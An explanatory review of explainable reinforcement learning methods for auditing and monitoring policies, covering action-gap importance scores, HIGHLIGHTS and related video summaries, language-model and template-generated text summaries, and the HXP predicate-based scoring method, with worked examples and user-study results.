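# Behaviour summaries and reusable importance scores for auditing and monitoring reinforcement learning policies

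## What auditors and monitors need from an explanation

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many runs, it shifts towards whatever earned more. The result is a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. People have trained policies to play video games, control robots and drive cars, but they can learn almost nothing about what such a network will do by reading its weights. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make these policies understandable.

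A behaviour summary is a short selection or description of an agent's past runs for a person to review, such as a video of a game-playing agent's most informative moments. An importance score is a number that measures how much the decision at one time step matters to an outcome. Auditors, who must approve a policy, and monitors, who supervise it in use, can use either, but the two groups need different things from it.

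### A robot near a stairwell

In a simple example, a robot carries parcels through a building with an open stairwell. At every time step the robot is in some state, which includes its position, heading and other sensor readings, and it can go straight on, left or right. A delivery earns 12 points, a fall down the stairwell loses 50, and either one ends the run. Every other step loses 0.1 points. The policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one complete run. The return is the total reward of the run, so a delivery after 20 ordinary steps returns 12 − 2 = 10. In many tasks the return also discounts later rewards, multiplying each by a factor that shrinks with delay, but this example doesn't need discounting. Together, the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities form a Markov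 decision process.

The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ afterwards. Suppose that in state A the robot is in an open hall, 20 steps from its destination. Going straight on has a Q-value of 10. A wrong turn to the left adds only two steps, because the policy corrects course immediately afterwards, so turning left has a Q-value of 9.8. Turning right has a Q-value of 9.7.

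State B is a narrow landing beside the stairwell. Going straight on is still worth 10, going left adds 80 steps and is worth 2, and going right leads to a fall and is worth −50. State C is a fork near the same stairwell. Straight on and left are equally short ways to the destination and are worth 10 each, and going right is worth −50.

### Two jobs with different questions

An auditor examines a policy, before deployment or after an incident, to judge whether it is fit for use. A monitor watches the policy while it runs, to decide when a person should look or step in. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, separate these two decisions, whether to deploy a learned policy and when to take control from it while it is running.

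Before deployment, an auditor needs to know which situations a policy handles badly, but overall performance figures hide this. Huang and colleagues give the example of a would-be passenger who hears that a self-driving car has covered more than a million miles without an accident, but still cannot tell which situations it handles badly. Similarly, a 99% delivery rate for the robot does not show whether all the failures were at the stairwell. People also need to check more than competence. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020) gives the example of a clinician who needs to understand the treatment regime an agent recommends in order to judge whether it fits the patient's preferences.

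After an incident, an auditor needs to explain a single run. Suppose a robot has fallen down the stairs and the log holds 300 steps. The auditor has to find the decision that led to the fall, which may not be the last one. If the robot turned towards the landing 40 steps earlier for no good reason, the auditor should focus on that turn. She has time to replay the log, rerun the policy in a simulator if one exists, and leave a computation running overnight.

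A monitor has to decide whether the current step needs human intervention before the policy acts and without knowing how the run will end. Huang and colleagues point out that people who distrust a robot interfere unnecessarily and lose much of its benefit, while people who over-trust it expect correct behaviour in situations it cannot handle. To help the monitor at the moment of decision, an explanation has to be ready before the action is and cover states that no one has reviewed. Its numbers also have to mean the same thing at step 12 as at step 200, or she can't set an alarm threshold. A summary can help her only in advance, by teaching her what to watch for.

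### Three versions of the action gap

The simplest importance scores come straight from Q-values. An action gap measures how much better the best action is than the alternatives, and papers differ on which alternatives to count. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, the work behind the best-known video summaries, subtract the worst:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Huang and colleagues subtract the mean value of all actions from the value of the best action, and treat a state as critical when the difference exceeds a chosen threshold. Another version, which *I Don't Think So* (2021) adopts from Huber and colleagues, subtracts the value of the second-best action instead. The three versions give the following results for the robot.

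| State | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus mean | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open hall | 10, 9.8, 9.7 | 0.3 | about 0.17 | 0.2 |
| B, landing | 10, 2, −50 | 60 | about 22.7 | 8 |
| C, fork | 10, 10, −50 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

The first measure gives B and C the same score, although C has two equally good actions out of three and B has only one good action. The mean separates them slightly. The second-best version separates them completely, but oddly ranks the fork by the stairwell below the open hall.

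All of these results are correctly calculated, but the formulas measure different losses. Best minus worst is the loss from the most damaging single mistake. Best minus mean is the expected loss from one uniformly random action. This is close to Huang and colleagues' verbal description of a critical state as one where acting randomly produces a much worse result than acting optimally. Best minus second-best is the smallest possible loss from taking any action other than the best one. C matters a lot to someone worried about a sensor glitch that sends the robot the wrong way, but someone checking whether the policy has learned to tell good routes from mediocre ones can skip it.

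Best minus worst also degrades as the number of actions grows. Amir and Amir acknowledge this, noting that an agent with many actions available may never consider the worst one. If the robot has a fourth action, "cut power to the brakes", worth −50 everywhere, states A, B and C all score 60. The mean version degrades less, with scores of about 15, 32 and 30, but the open hall still goes from negligible to half as important as the landing.

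A more serious difficulty for an auditor is that the Q-values are usually the agent's own estimates. Suppose training never included a fall, and the robot's network values the right turn at B at 9.5 instead of −50. The gap between the best and worst Q-values at B then drops from 60 to 8, and the most dangerous spot in the building moves down the list because the agent has not learned that it is dangerous. Amir and Amir also acknowledge that weak agents are likely to miss states that people would consider important. They suggest pooling scores from several agents, which would help only if some of those agents had encountered the stairwell.

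Even with perfect Q-values, a large gap shows how much is at stake in a state but not how likely the policy is to make a mistake there. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example from a small version of Pac-Man. In a scenario where the aim is to eat the food, the states with high scores are those where Pac-Man is directly beside it, because eating the food is worth much more than walking away. A monitor who relied on the gap alone would be alerted in these states, even though the right move is obvious and the policy needs no guidance.

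### What a one-state summary keeps, and what a table keeps

Many summaries are built from importance scores, most of which are then discarded. *I Don't Think So* describes how to build a summary from any importance function, by keeping the $k$ trajectories from the agent's recorded runs that maximise the function, where $k$ is the budget. Each trajectory includes some steps before and after the important state, because a single state means little to a viewer. Any score can therefore produce a summary, but the scores can't be recovered from the summary because it carries no information about the states it left out.

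With a budget of one, the robot's summary under best minus mean is a clip of the landing, where the robot approaches B, goes straight on, and gets past. Under best minus worst, B and C tie. The algorithm in *HIGHLIGHTS* replaces a kept state only when a new one scores strictly higher, so the auditor sees whichever of the two the robot reached first. In either case, she learns something concrete about what the policy does near a stairwell, but not that a second state scored as high or nearly as high, or that the hall scored almost nothing.

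A stored table would keep all three rows: A 0.3, B 60, C 60. It contains no picture of the landing and no record of which way the robot went, so it is almost useless for getting to know the policy. But when the robot later reaches C, a monitoring program can look up the score of 60 and alert someone. If the robot reaches a state D that has no row, the program has no score to look up. A network trained to produce the scores would return one for D too, but it might be wrong.

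Three distinctions are therefore useful for both kinds of explanation. The first is what is explained, which can be a whole policy, a single run or a single step. The second is when the computation happens, which can be during training, after a run or while the policy is acting. The third is whether the result can be used to score states that come up later. A video summary usually explains the whole policy, is computed before anyone watches it, and can be shown to a hundred viewers, but it doesn't score new states. An action gap explains a single step and takes little compute if the agent's training has already produced a Q-network. Without one, the values must be estimated by simulation. At 100 simulated runs for each of three actions, scoring every step of the 300-step log would take 90,000 runs, and another log of the same length would take as many again.

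Published taxonomies of explainable reinforcement learning sort methods mostly by what they explain, but they disagree on the details. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, separate explanations of which state features drove an action, explanations through the training process or the parts of the decision process, and policy-level explanations of long-term behaviour. They class summaries of important states as policy-level. They put EDGE, which predicts a run's final reward and marks the time steps that contributed to it, in the second class, with methods that decompose the reward. Saulières (2026), in a later survey with the same main title, finds no consensus on a taxonomy and proposes sorting methods by whether they explain a policy, a sequence or an action. Summaries are again policy-level, but EDGE is in a small sequence-level group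 of methods that look for the important elements of one run. Saulières lists 176 works under policies, 90 under actions and only 13 under sequences, so an auditor who needs to explain a single bad run has the least literature to draw on. Only a minority of works in either survey tested explanations with people. Saulières counts user studies in 55 of the 238 works placed directly in the field, and Milani and colleagues counted them in 12 of 49.

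### Paying once for many explanations

Within that sequence-level group, Saulières distinguishes methods that learn a model upstream, before anyone asks for an explanation, from methods that use the environment's own reward and transition functions. This distinction matters more here than the labels do. Amortised explanations are the upstream kind. They come from a model trained once across many cases, which then needs only a single forward pass, one run of an input through its network, to explain each new case. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (2023), a survey of ways to speed up explanation, contrasts this with methods that compute each explanation from scratch. A mask network, trained to identify the steps at which an agent's action can be randomised without changing its return, applies the same idea to importance scores.

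If training an explainer takes time $F$, each amortised explanation takes $a$, and each fresh one takes a longer time $b$, the training saves time overall after $F/(b-a)$ explanations. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trained an explainer for an image classifier in about 4.5 hours on four GPUs. It took roughly 1,000 explanations for the total runtime, including training, to match that of a slow method that runs an optimisation for each image. Matching two faster methods took about 14,000 and 19,000 explanations, and adding a few refinement steps to each explanation raised the last figure above 50,000.

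These numbers come from images and won't transfer directly to a robot, but they give a rough sense of scale. An auditor investigating one incident will never need 1,000 explanations. A monitor who scores every step of a robot that acts once a second will reach 1,000 in 17 minutes and 19,000 in a little over five hours. She may want the trained explainer even before then, because computing each score from scratch is no use to her if it takes ten seconds, even if it takes less compute in total.

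Training an explainer need not take most of the compute. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) compares the compute for training one with the compute for KernelSHAP, which estimates each input feature's contribution to a prediction by querying the model on many subsets of the features. Fifty passes through the training data took as much compute as about 182 more subset queries per data point. KernelSHAP was already using more than 512 queries per point, and another 182 would not have improved its estimates meaningfully. Someone who already has a large batch of scores computed through repeated queries can therefore train a network on them with modest extra compute.

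Amortised methods can lose fidelity, meaning how well an explanation matches what actually affects the agent's behaviour or return. *Efficient XAI Techniques* identifies the balance between effectiveness and efficiency as an open problem for these methods. For example, the robot's logs contain thousands of hallway steps and perhaps four on the landing. A network trained to reproduce the best-minus-worst scores could learn the hallways almost perfectly and have a very small average error, yet return 3 for state B, where the true score is 60.

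## Summaries of a game-playing agent in video and in words

The simplest way to show people how a policy behaves is to play them recordings of it, but most of any recording is dull. Amir and Amir note that people watching a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. In 2018 they proposed HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks clips by action gap. Researchers have since proposed several other kinds of summary, including written ones, and have often used HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline.

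### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

HIGHLIGHTS needs the policy, its Q-values and a simulator. It runs the agent in the simulator and, at every step, computes the gap between the best and worst Q-values. It also keeps the latest 40 states and actions in a buffer. It stores clips in a priority queue, ordered by the gap at the state each clip was chosen for. Until the queue holds $k$ clips, a clip for any state can be added. After that, a new clip is added only if its gap is larger than the smallest in the queue, and it replaces the clip with the smallest gap.

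After a state enters the summary, the simulation runs for 10 more steps and the algorithm saves the buffer as a clip. Each clip contains the important state, the 29 states before it and the 10 after it. In experiments with the game Ms. Pac-Man, Amir and Amir kept five clips from 50 simulated games, so a viewer saw 200 states.

To prevent overlapping clips, the algorithm ignores new candidates until 50 states have passed since the last entry, so it can miss a more important state that comes soon after. Suppose the smallest gap in the queue is 40, and at step 600 a ghost comes near Pac-Man and the gap rises to 45. That state enters the queue, and its clip ends at step 610. At step 620 the ghost has almost cornered Pac-Man and the gap is 300, but the algorithm isn't accepting candidates yet. The summary therefore shows the ghost's approach but not Pac-Man's escape. A similar escape will probably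 come up in another of the 50 games, but an auditor looking for a rare failure can't rely on it happening again.

Amir and Amir select clips while the simulation runs because this takes less time and memory than storing every game and searching it later. It also lets a developer build the summary during the agent's training with no added overhead. They say the algorithm would be easy to adapt for stored runs. A version that searched the whole record before choosing could avoid missing the escape.

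Five clips can also all show the same thing if the most important moments in a game look alike. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV addresses this by comparing each new state with the most similar stored state, measured for example by the distance between their feature values. It replaces the stored state's clip only if the new state has a larger gap. The summary can then keep a clip of a moderately important situation, because clips of very different, more important situations no longer replace it.

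This doesn't guarantee variety, because every new state has some nearest neighbour in the summary, however poor the match. If a new kind of danger has a gap of 50 and its nearest neighbour has a gap of 60, the new danger is left out, even if an unrelated clip with a gap of 5 stays in.

### The Pac-Man experiments of 2018

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that differed only in how long they had trained. The agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. A pellet was worth 10 points, a power pellet 50 and a ghost 200. Eating a power pellet let Pac-Man eat ghosts for a short time. The clips did not show the score, so viewers had to judge the agents by their play.

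In the first experiment, 40 people recruited online looked at summaries of two agents side by side and chose which agent should play for them. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Everyone compared all three pairs of agents under three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, the first five clips from the agent's play, and five clips drawn at random.

People chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer under two conditions, was 12.09 against the first-seen clips and 2.38 against the random clips. If people were right half the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean they were right about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. By the paper's scale, 2.38 is a small effect and 12.09 a large one. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one pair, the 400-game and 2,000-game agents.

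The first-seen clips did worst on the 200-game and 2,000-game agents, which should have been the easiest pair. The best agent apparently took more risks early, and several viewers wrote that it looked reckless. Anyone who audits a policy by watching it until they run out of time could be misled in the same way, because the opening minutes of a run can make a better policy look worse.

The second experiment, with 48 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with HIGHLIGHTS and random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most with the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, where its odds ratio against HIGHLIGHTS was 4.2. The difference was not significant for the other two pairs. Viewers' explanations suggest that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped because its summary of the weakest agent included a clip of a ghost catching Pac-Man, while the summary of the 400-game agent showed it eating ghosts. Across all pairs,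 the odds ratios against random clips were 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

These results were early evidence that a short, well-chosen video can improve people's judgement of an agent, but the agents were simple even for 2018. Their Q-values were weighted sums of seven game features, with no neural network. The task was also easier than an audit, because someone can correctly prefer the 2,000-game agent to the 400-game agent without knowing whether either is fit for use.

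### Confidence that does not track accuracy

Participants also rated their confidence in each choice, but these ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, people did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips on the pair of 400-game and 2,000-game agents, but they were no more confident. On the other two pairs, accuracy did not differ significantly, but people were significantly more confident with random clips on one pair and with HIGHLIGHTS on the other. (The paper labels both pairs "low-difficulty", evidently a misprint, so it isn't clear which was which.) In the second experiment, people were again more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident.

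Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. An auditor has to decide when to stop looking, and if she stops when she feels sure, she may approve a policy after watching five clips that happen to be reassuring. She would do better to predict what the policy will do in situations she hasn't seen and then check her predictions in the simulator.

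The Pac-Man study also hints at a problem with using a weak agent's own Q-values to choose the clips. People significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the 2,000-game agent. The paper suggests that the less trained agents may have had less accurate Q-values, which led to less useful clips, or may have had fewer skills to show. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the first would be a problem for auditors, who most need help with weak policies.

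Clips also don't show how often an event happens. A clip of a ghost catching Pac-Man looks the same whether this happened in one game out of 50 or in 40 of them. Participants sometimes justified their choices by pointing to specific events, and Amir and Amir recommend that summaries convey how likely each situation is, so that people don't give such events too much or too little weight. A count beside each clip would help in a safety audit, but the algorithm would have to recognise similar situations across games to produce one.

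### Showing where two policies disagree

Separate summaries may not help an auditor choose between two competent policies. Both agents may rate the same states as most important and act alike in them, so their videos look alike even if the policies differ in many other states. *I Don't Think So* proposes a joint summary made from states where the two agents choose different actions.

One agent, the leader, plays the game while the program checks what the other agent would do in each state. When the two choose different actions, the other agent takes over for a few steps and the program records where it ends up. The program then resets the simulator to the point of disagreement and the leader continues. After a set number of games the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the game they reach.

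This usually produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the program ranks them. It first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, because two agents' estimates may not be on the same scale. The value of a state is then the sum of the two agents' highest rescaled Q-values there. If the leader reaches state $s_L$ and the other agent reaches $s_D$ after the same number of steps, the importance of the disagreement is

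$$|V(s_L) - V(s_D)|$$

Looking ahead like this filters out disagreements with no lasting effect. Two agents may overtake a lorry on opposite sides and end up in almost the same place. Their disagreement then scores close to zero, even if each agent gave the other's choice a low Q-value.

The first user study used the game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The 74 participants saw either joint summaries or separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries of three agents, which averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. HIGHLIGHTS used best minus second-best as its score here. People who saw separate summaries struggled to pick the better agent, and many thought the best one was indecisive. The researchers suspect that a single clip of the frog hopping between logs was responsible. People who saw joint summaries did significantly better on all three pairs.

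The second study, with 45 people, produced weaker evidence. It was a simple goal-identification test using three driving agents trained with different goals, such as speed or distance from other cars. Participants judged which agent showed a given trait more strongly. Joint summaries did significantly better on one pair of agents, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping agent all happened to show it in the bottom lane, which misled people about its goal. Joint summaries did worse on one question about another pair, though not significantly. Some of their clips showed an agent speeding along an empty lane, which made it look less careful about distance than it was. With only five clips, either method can mislead people by chance.

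Joint summaries suit an auditor comparing a retrained policy with the version it will replace. They show only where the two versions disagree, so they can't reveal a fault that both share. If both versions of the parcel robot turn right at the landing and fall, the joint summary leaves the landing out.

### Choosing clips that help people predict

The self-test suggested above, predicting a policy's actions in unseen situations, can also guide the choice of clips. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, choose the summary from which a viewer could best reconstruct the rest of the policy. If $T$ is a set of $k$ examples of states and actions, $M$ is a model of how people generalise from examples, and $\pi^*$ is the true policy, they look for

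$$\max_{T}\; \rho\big(\hat\pi(T,M),\, \pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |T| = k$$

Here $\hat\pi(T,M)$ is the policy that the modelled viewer would infer from the examples, and $\rho$ measures how similar that policy is to the true one. In practice, the search uses greedy methods, which add one example or short run at a time.

Which examples a summary should include depends on how people reason from them, and Lage and colleagues consider two possibilities. In imitation learning, a viewer expects the agent to do whatever it did in similar states. In inverse reinforcement learning, a viewer infers the agent's goal and then predicts how it would pursue it. To build a summary for imitation learning, the program repeatedly adds the example that most reduces prediction errors on the remaining states. For inverse reinforcement learning, it adds short runs that rule out as many wrong reward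 functions as possible.

In computer simulations, reconstruction usually went best when the summary matched the simulated viewer's way of reasoning. Results were more mixed in the study with 147 people, who saw a summary and then predicted the agent's action in nine new states. Some saw an HIV treatment simulator with disguised medical names, in which the agent chose among four combinations of two drugs. In this group, 78% described reasoning by similarity. They predicted 45% of actions correctly with imitation-based summaries and 33% with reward-based ones, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

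The other participants saw an agent moving around a grid of coloured tiles. Their accuracy was about the same with either type of summary (38% and 37%). How they reasoned seemed to matter much more. Those who described working out the agent's goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. People weren't assigned a way of reasoning, so those who looked for a goal may have been better at the task anyway.

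This approach avoids one weakness of HIGHLIGHTS because it doesn't rank states by the agent's Q-values. But even with the better type of summary, people mispredicted more than half of the agent's actions, which should worry an auditor who needs to know what the policy will do. The imitation version also treats all errors alike, so for the parcel robot it would favour examples from the hallways over one from the landing. Lage and colleagues suggest combining their approach with measures of importance, which might correct for this.

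### Ranking whole runs

A run made up of important states isn't always informative. Amir and Amir suggested scoring whole trajectories as a next step, and Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) do this in *Know your Trajectory*. They multiply the action gap at each step by a second term and average the products over the run. Of the several second terms they tried, the best was the estimated value of the current state relative to that of the final state, which they treat as closeness to the goal.

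They tested the ranking on both good and bad runs collected throughout training. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a small spacecraft, the top five runs by the combined score had an average reward of 207.13 and lasted about 319 steps. The top five by action gap alone averaged 116.87, and all ran to the 1,000-step limit without landing properly. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum, the difference was small, with average rewards of −67.8 and −69.0.

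Clifford and colleagues then replayed the best run under each ranking, replacing the agent's action at one step at a time and letting the policy continue from there. For the run chosen by the combined score, every change in Acrobot made the run longer, and the changes in LunarLander consistently lowered the reward. For the run chosen by action gap alone, some changes improved the result. Replays like these give an auditor concrete evidence of why the agent took one path and not another.

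The ranking itself is less useful to an auditor, who usually wants to find failures. A score that rewards high estimated value will favour successful runs, which anyone with the logs could find by sorting on total reward. Reversing the ranking wouldn't reliably find failures, because a low score can also mean that little was at stake. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers less insight into a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all of similar quality. They did not test the explanations with people.

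### A language model writes the summary

All of these methods leave viewers to find the patterns themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a large language model to find them instead. It runs the agent for 50 episodes and turns each observation and action into a sentence or phrase by fixed rules, such as "move forward" or "turn left". It stores these captions with the episode number, step number and reward so far. It then puts the whole record into a prompt, with a description of the task and instructions to look for recurring behaviour, inconsistencies and measures of performance.

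The model, gpt-4-turbo, writes ten summaries. The program converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the ten lists, and selects the summary whose list is fifth closest to the average. Admoni and colleagues found that summaries nearest the average were too general and those furthest away too specific. The method doesn't need Q-values, so a policy's blind spots can't distort the choice of episodes. However, it requires a reliable way to put observations into words, which is easy in the small grid worlds of MiniGrid, the test environment they used, but much harder for a robot with a camera.

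Admoni and colleagues compared the generated summaries with those of six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning. Each student watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote a summary under similar instructions. With partial matches counted as half, the generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the points in the generated summaries. The researchers conclude that hallucinations, plausible statements with no basis in the input, were rare. But the students had seen only a couple of minutes of play, so they may have accepted false claims about the 50 episodes or rejected true ones.

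#### The user study

The user study compared these texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed the answers of 192. The texts and videos summarised three agents in an environment called Unlock, where an agent must find a key and open a door within 70 steps. One agent could see everything ahead of it and succeeded in 93% of episodes. Another could see only a 3 × 3 patch and succeeded in 77%. The third acted at random and never succeeded.

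In the first task, people watched two minutes of ordinary play and then judged both kinds of summary. The text scored higher on all eight questions, including clarity, usefulness and accuracy. Most people (75.5%) chose the text as the better summary for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

In the second task, each person received only texts or only videos and had to match each summary to one of three short clips of different agents. Both groups did better than guessing, but the difference between them was not significant for any of the three agents, with p-values between 0.30 and 0.42. This is weak support for the abstract's claim that the texts "match or surpass" the videos on this task, since the data give no good evidence that the texts were better, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two are equal. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text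 were significantly more confident than those who watched the video, but not significantly more accurate. The same problem appeared in the Pac-Man experiments seven years earlier.

#### Claims that the runs do not support

All the students rejected one statement about an agent in another environment, that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The full sample summary that Admoni and colleagues print, for the agent with the wide view, also refers to 70 episodes, although the program logged 50. The prompt lists 70 as the maximum length of an episode, so the model probably mistook that for the number of episodes.

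The same summary wrongly describes the agent as having a limited range of perception and needing to move closer to detect distant objects, when it could see every cell in front of it. The prompt included an instruction to work out the agent's field of vision and a warning that the agent might see only part of the grid, which may have encouraged the mistake. An auditor who believed the summary might ask for better sensors that the agent doesn't need.

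The summary describes the agent as proficient and somewhat variable but doesn't report how often or where it fails, an omission that may matter more than either error. It leaves out the success rates requested in the prompt and gives the agent's typical number of steps only for successful episodes. At a success rate of 93%, three or four of the 50 logged episodes would be expected to end in failure.

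Some participants also thought the text contained information that it could not have. One wrote that it explained why the agent turned random corners, and another reported having identified "many strategies and code that the agent is using". The language model had no access to the agent's network or code, only a log of what the agent observed and did, so any reason it gave was a guess that fitted the log. People watching video are at least aware that they are interpreting what they see, as several participants remarked, whereas fluent text hides the fact that it is an interpretation.

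Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips from the logs to each pattern described in the text, so that readers could check it. Newer language models will probably make fewer mistakes than gpt-4-turbo, but an auditor would still need to compare each claim with the logs. A short program can do some of that work without a language model by counting episodes, failures and steps exactly.

### Text that can be checked against the runs

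Two papers from 2026 take the more cautious approach of generating the sentences from templates. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise teams of agents that each act on their own limited view. From the logs of one episode, their program draws a diagram showing which tasks the team completed, which agents completed them, and which tasks had to come before others. They prove that the diagram includes all of each agent's tasks and preserves their order.

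The program also answers questions such as when two agents will do a task, by combining diagrams from many simulated episodes. If task A always comes before task C in these episodes but the order of B and C is unclear, the answer is that A must be complete before C and that B *may* need to be. Boggess and colleagues report that in two user studies, the diagrams and answers significantly improved people's performance on questions about the agents. However, the answer will be wrong if the team can do C without A in some situation that never came up in the simulated episodes.

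*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tests the text by turning it back into a policy. A user might ask when a program that controls a mobile-phone antenna will tilt it upwards. A language model translates the question into a database query, which retrieves the relevant logged steps. The method then sorts each measurement into levels such as low, medium and high, groups similar steps, and keeps the common combinations. A template turns these into a sentence, such as a statement that the antenna tilts up when interference is below medium and throughput is low. The method also reports how often each combination occurs, which video clips do not show.

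Terra and colleagues also tried having three language models, two from DeepSeek and one from Mistral, write the sentences. The models left out some information and misreported some observations, so the researchers kept the template. All three models were fairly small, and a stronger one might not fail in the same way.

To check an explanation, the program converts it into rules for choosing an action in each state. The rules can then be scored by how many logged states they fail to cover, how often the same condition appears under different actions, how well they predict the policy's logged actions, and how much reward the agent earns by following them. An auditor can use these scores to measure the explanation's fidelity without asking people whether they find the text convincing.

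More detailed text was more faithful but longer. Across four environments, describing each measurement on six levels instead of two raised the accuracy of predicted actions from 74.7% to 79.8%. It also raised the average number of conditions in an explanation from about 15 to 21, which is a lot for a person to keep in mind. In MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, refined rules with five levels matched the policy on 93.7% of steps and could complete the task in some episodes.

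However, predicting most of a policy's actions correctly isn't enough to reproduce its results. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, two-level rules predicted about 73% of the policy's actions but earned only about 17% of the highest reward recorded there. One way of setting the levels predicted actions slightly better than another but earned a lower reward. A few wrong moves can drop the pole, and accuracy scores weight them the same as harmless ones.

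Unlike a video, these rules can be applied to states that come up later. A monitoring program could compare each action of a running policy with the action the rules predict, and alert someone when they differ. When no rule covers a state, the program uses the rule with the closest condition, which may be a poor guide in situations absent from the logs. The rules also have no importance scores, so an unexpected turn in an open hall would raise the same alert as one beside the stairwell.

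## Explaining one recorded run against a stated question

An auditor with the log of the parcel robot's fall needs to know which of the 300 decisions made the fall more likely. She can't get this from most summaries. HIGHLIGHTS, for example, would rank the 300 states by action gap, whatever she wanted to know about them. *Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2023) presents History eXplanation via Predicates (HXP), a method that starts from the user's question. The user supplies a recorded run and a predicate, which is a condition that any state either meets or fails, such as "the robot is at the bottom of the stairwell". HXP gives each action in the run a score from −1 to 1 for how much it raised the probability of meeting the condition, compared with the other actions available at that step.

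### How HXP scores an action

The program starts from a state in the log and works out every state the action could lead to, with its probability. From each of these it follows the policy, branching again over everything the environment might do, until it reaches a horizon of $k$ steps. The utility of the action is the total probability of the final states that meet the condition $d$:

$$u_d(S_p)=\sum_{(s,\,pr)\in S_p,\; s\,\models\, d} pr$$

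Here $S_p$ is the set of final states $s$ with their probabilities $pr$, and $s \models d$ means that $s$ meets the condition. If the condition is a fall, a utility of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the robot will have fallen by the horizon if it takes this action now and follows its policy afterwards. The importance score is the utility of the action taken minus the average utility of the others:

$$\mathrm{imp}_d(s,a)=u_d\big(\mathrm{succ}^k_\pi(S_{(s,a)})\big)-\operatorname*{avg}_{a'\neq a}\,u_d\big(\mathrm{succ}^k_\pi(S_{(s,a')})\big)$$

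$S_{(s,a)}$ is the set of states that action $a$ can lead to, and $\mathrm{succ}^k_\pi$ follows the policy from there. A score of 1 means the condition is certain to hold after this action and impossible after any other, and −1 means the reverse. A score of 0 means the action is as likely to lead to the condition as the alternatives are on average.

The formula resembles the best-minus-mean action gap, but it measures probability instead of return, and it scores the action the agent took, which may not be the best one. It also doesn't use the agent's Q-values. If the robot's network wrongly values the right turn on the landing at 9.5, HXP will still give that turn a high score for falling, as long as the model of the building includes the stairwell.

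The condition must hold at the horizon itself. If the auditor asks about coming within a metre of the stairwell, a robot that does so at step 10 but is far away by the horizon doesn't meet the condition, unless its state records where it has been. By default the horizon is the length of the recorded run, counted from each action, so the evaluation of the last action in a five-step run depends partly on what might have happened after the log ends.

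### One step on a frozen lake

Saulières and colleagues tested HXP on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to a goal and loses if it falls into a hole. Because the ice is slippery, the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.6 and slips to each side with probability 0.2. In one five-action run, the agent stands beside a hole at step 1 (counting from 0) and chooses to move left, towards it. The condition is that the agent ends up in a hole.

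The calculation is short if the ice is slippery only for this one move and the agent then stays clear of holes. Moving left leads to the hole with probability 0.6. Moving up or down leads there only through a slip, with probability 0.2, and moving right can't lead there at all. The score for moving left is

$$0.6-\frac{0.2+0.2+0}{3}\approx 0.467$$

This matches the score that Saulières and colleagues report for their roughest approximation, which ignores later slips. (It also settles an ambiguity in the definition. The formula, read literally, allows $k$ steps after the action, while the description in words counts the action as the first of the $k$. The published figure fits the words.)

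The exact score, which allows for slips at every step, is 0.315. Moving left carries a risk of at least 0.6, so the other three moves must carry an average risk of at least 0.285. That is more than twice the 0.133 in the short calculation, because much of the danger in those moves comes from later slips.

The exact scores for the whole run are −0.323, 0.315, −0.262, −0.294 and −0.119. HXP displays the run as a row of pictures and draws a green frame around the highest-scoring action and its state. Here, that action is the move left at step 1. The framed steps are the summary of the run.

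In this run, however, the agent slipped and luckily missed the hole. The score measures the risk the agent took, regardless of what happened next, and every other action was safer than its alternatives were on average. Measuring risk helps an auditor separate a bad decision from bad luck, but she could be wrong to read the top-scoring action as the direct cause of a fall. HXP also doesn't explain why a trained policy chose a move with at least a 60% chance of falling, so she would have to investigate that separately.

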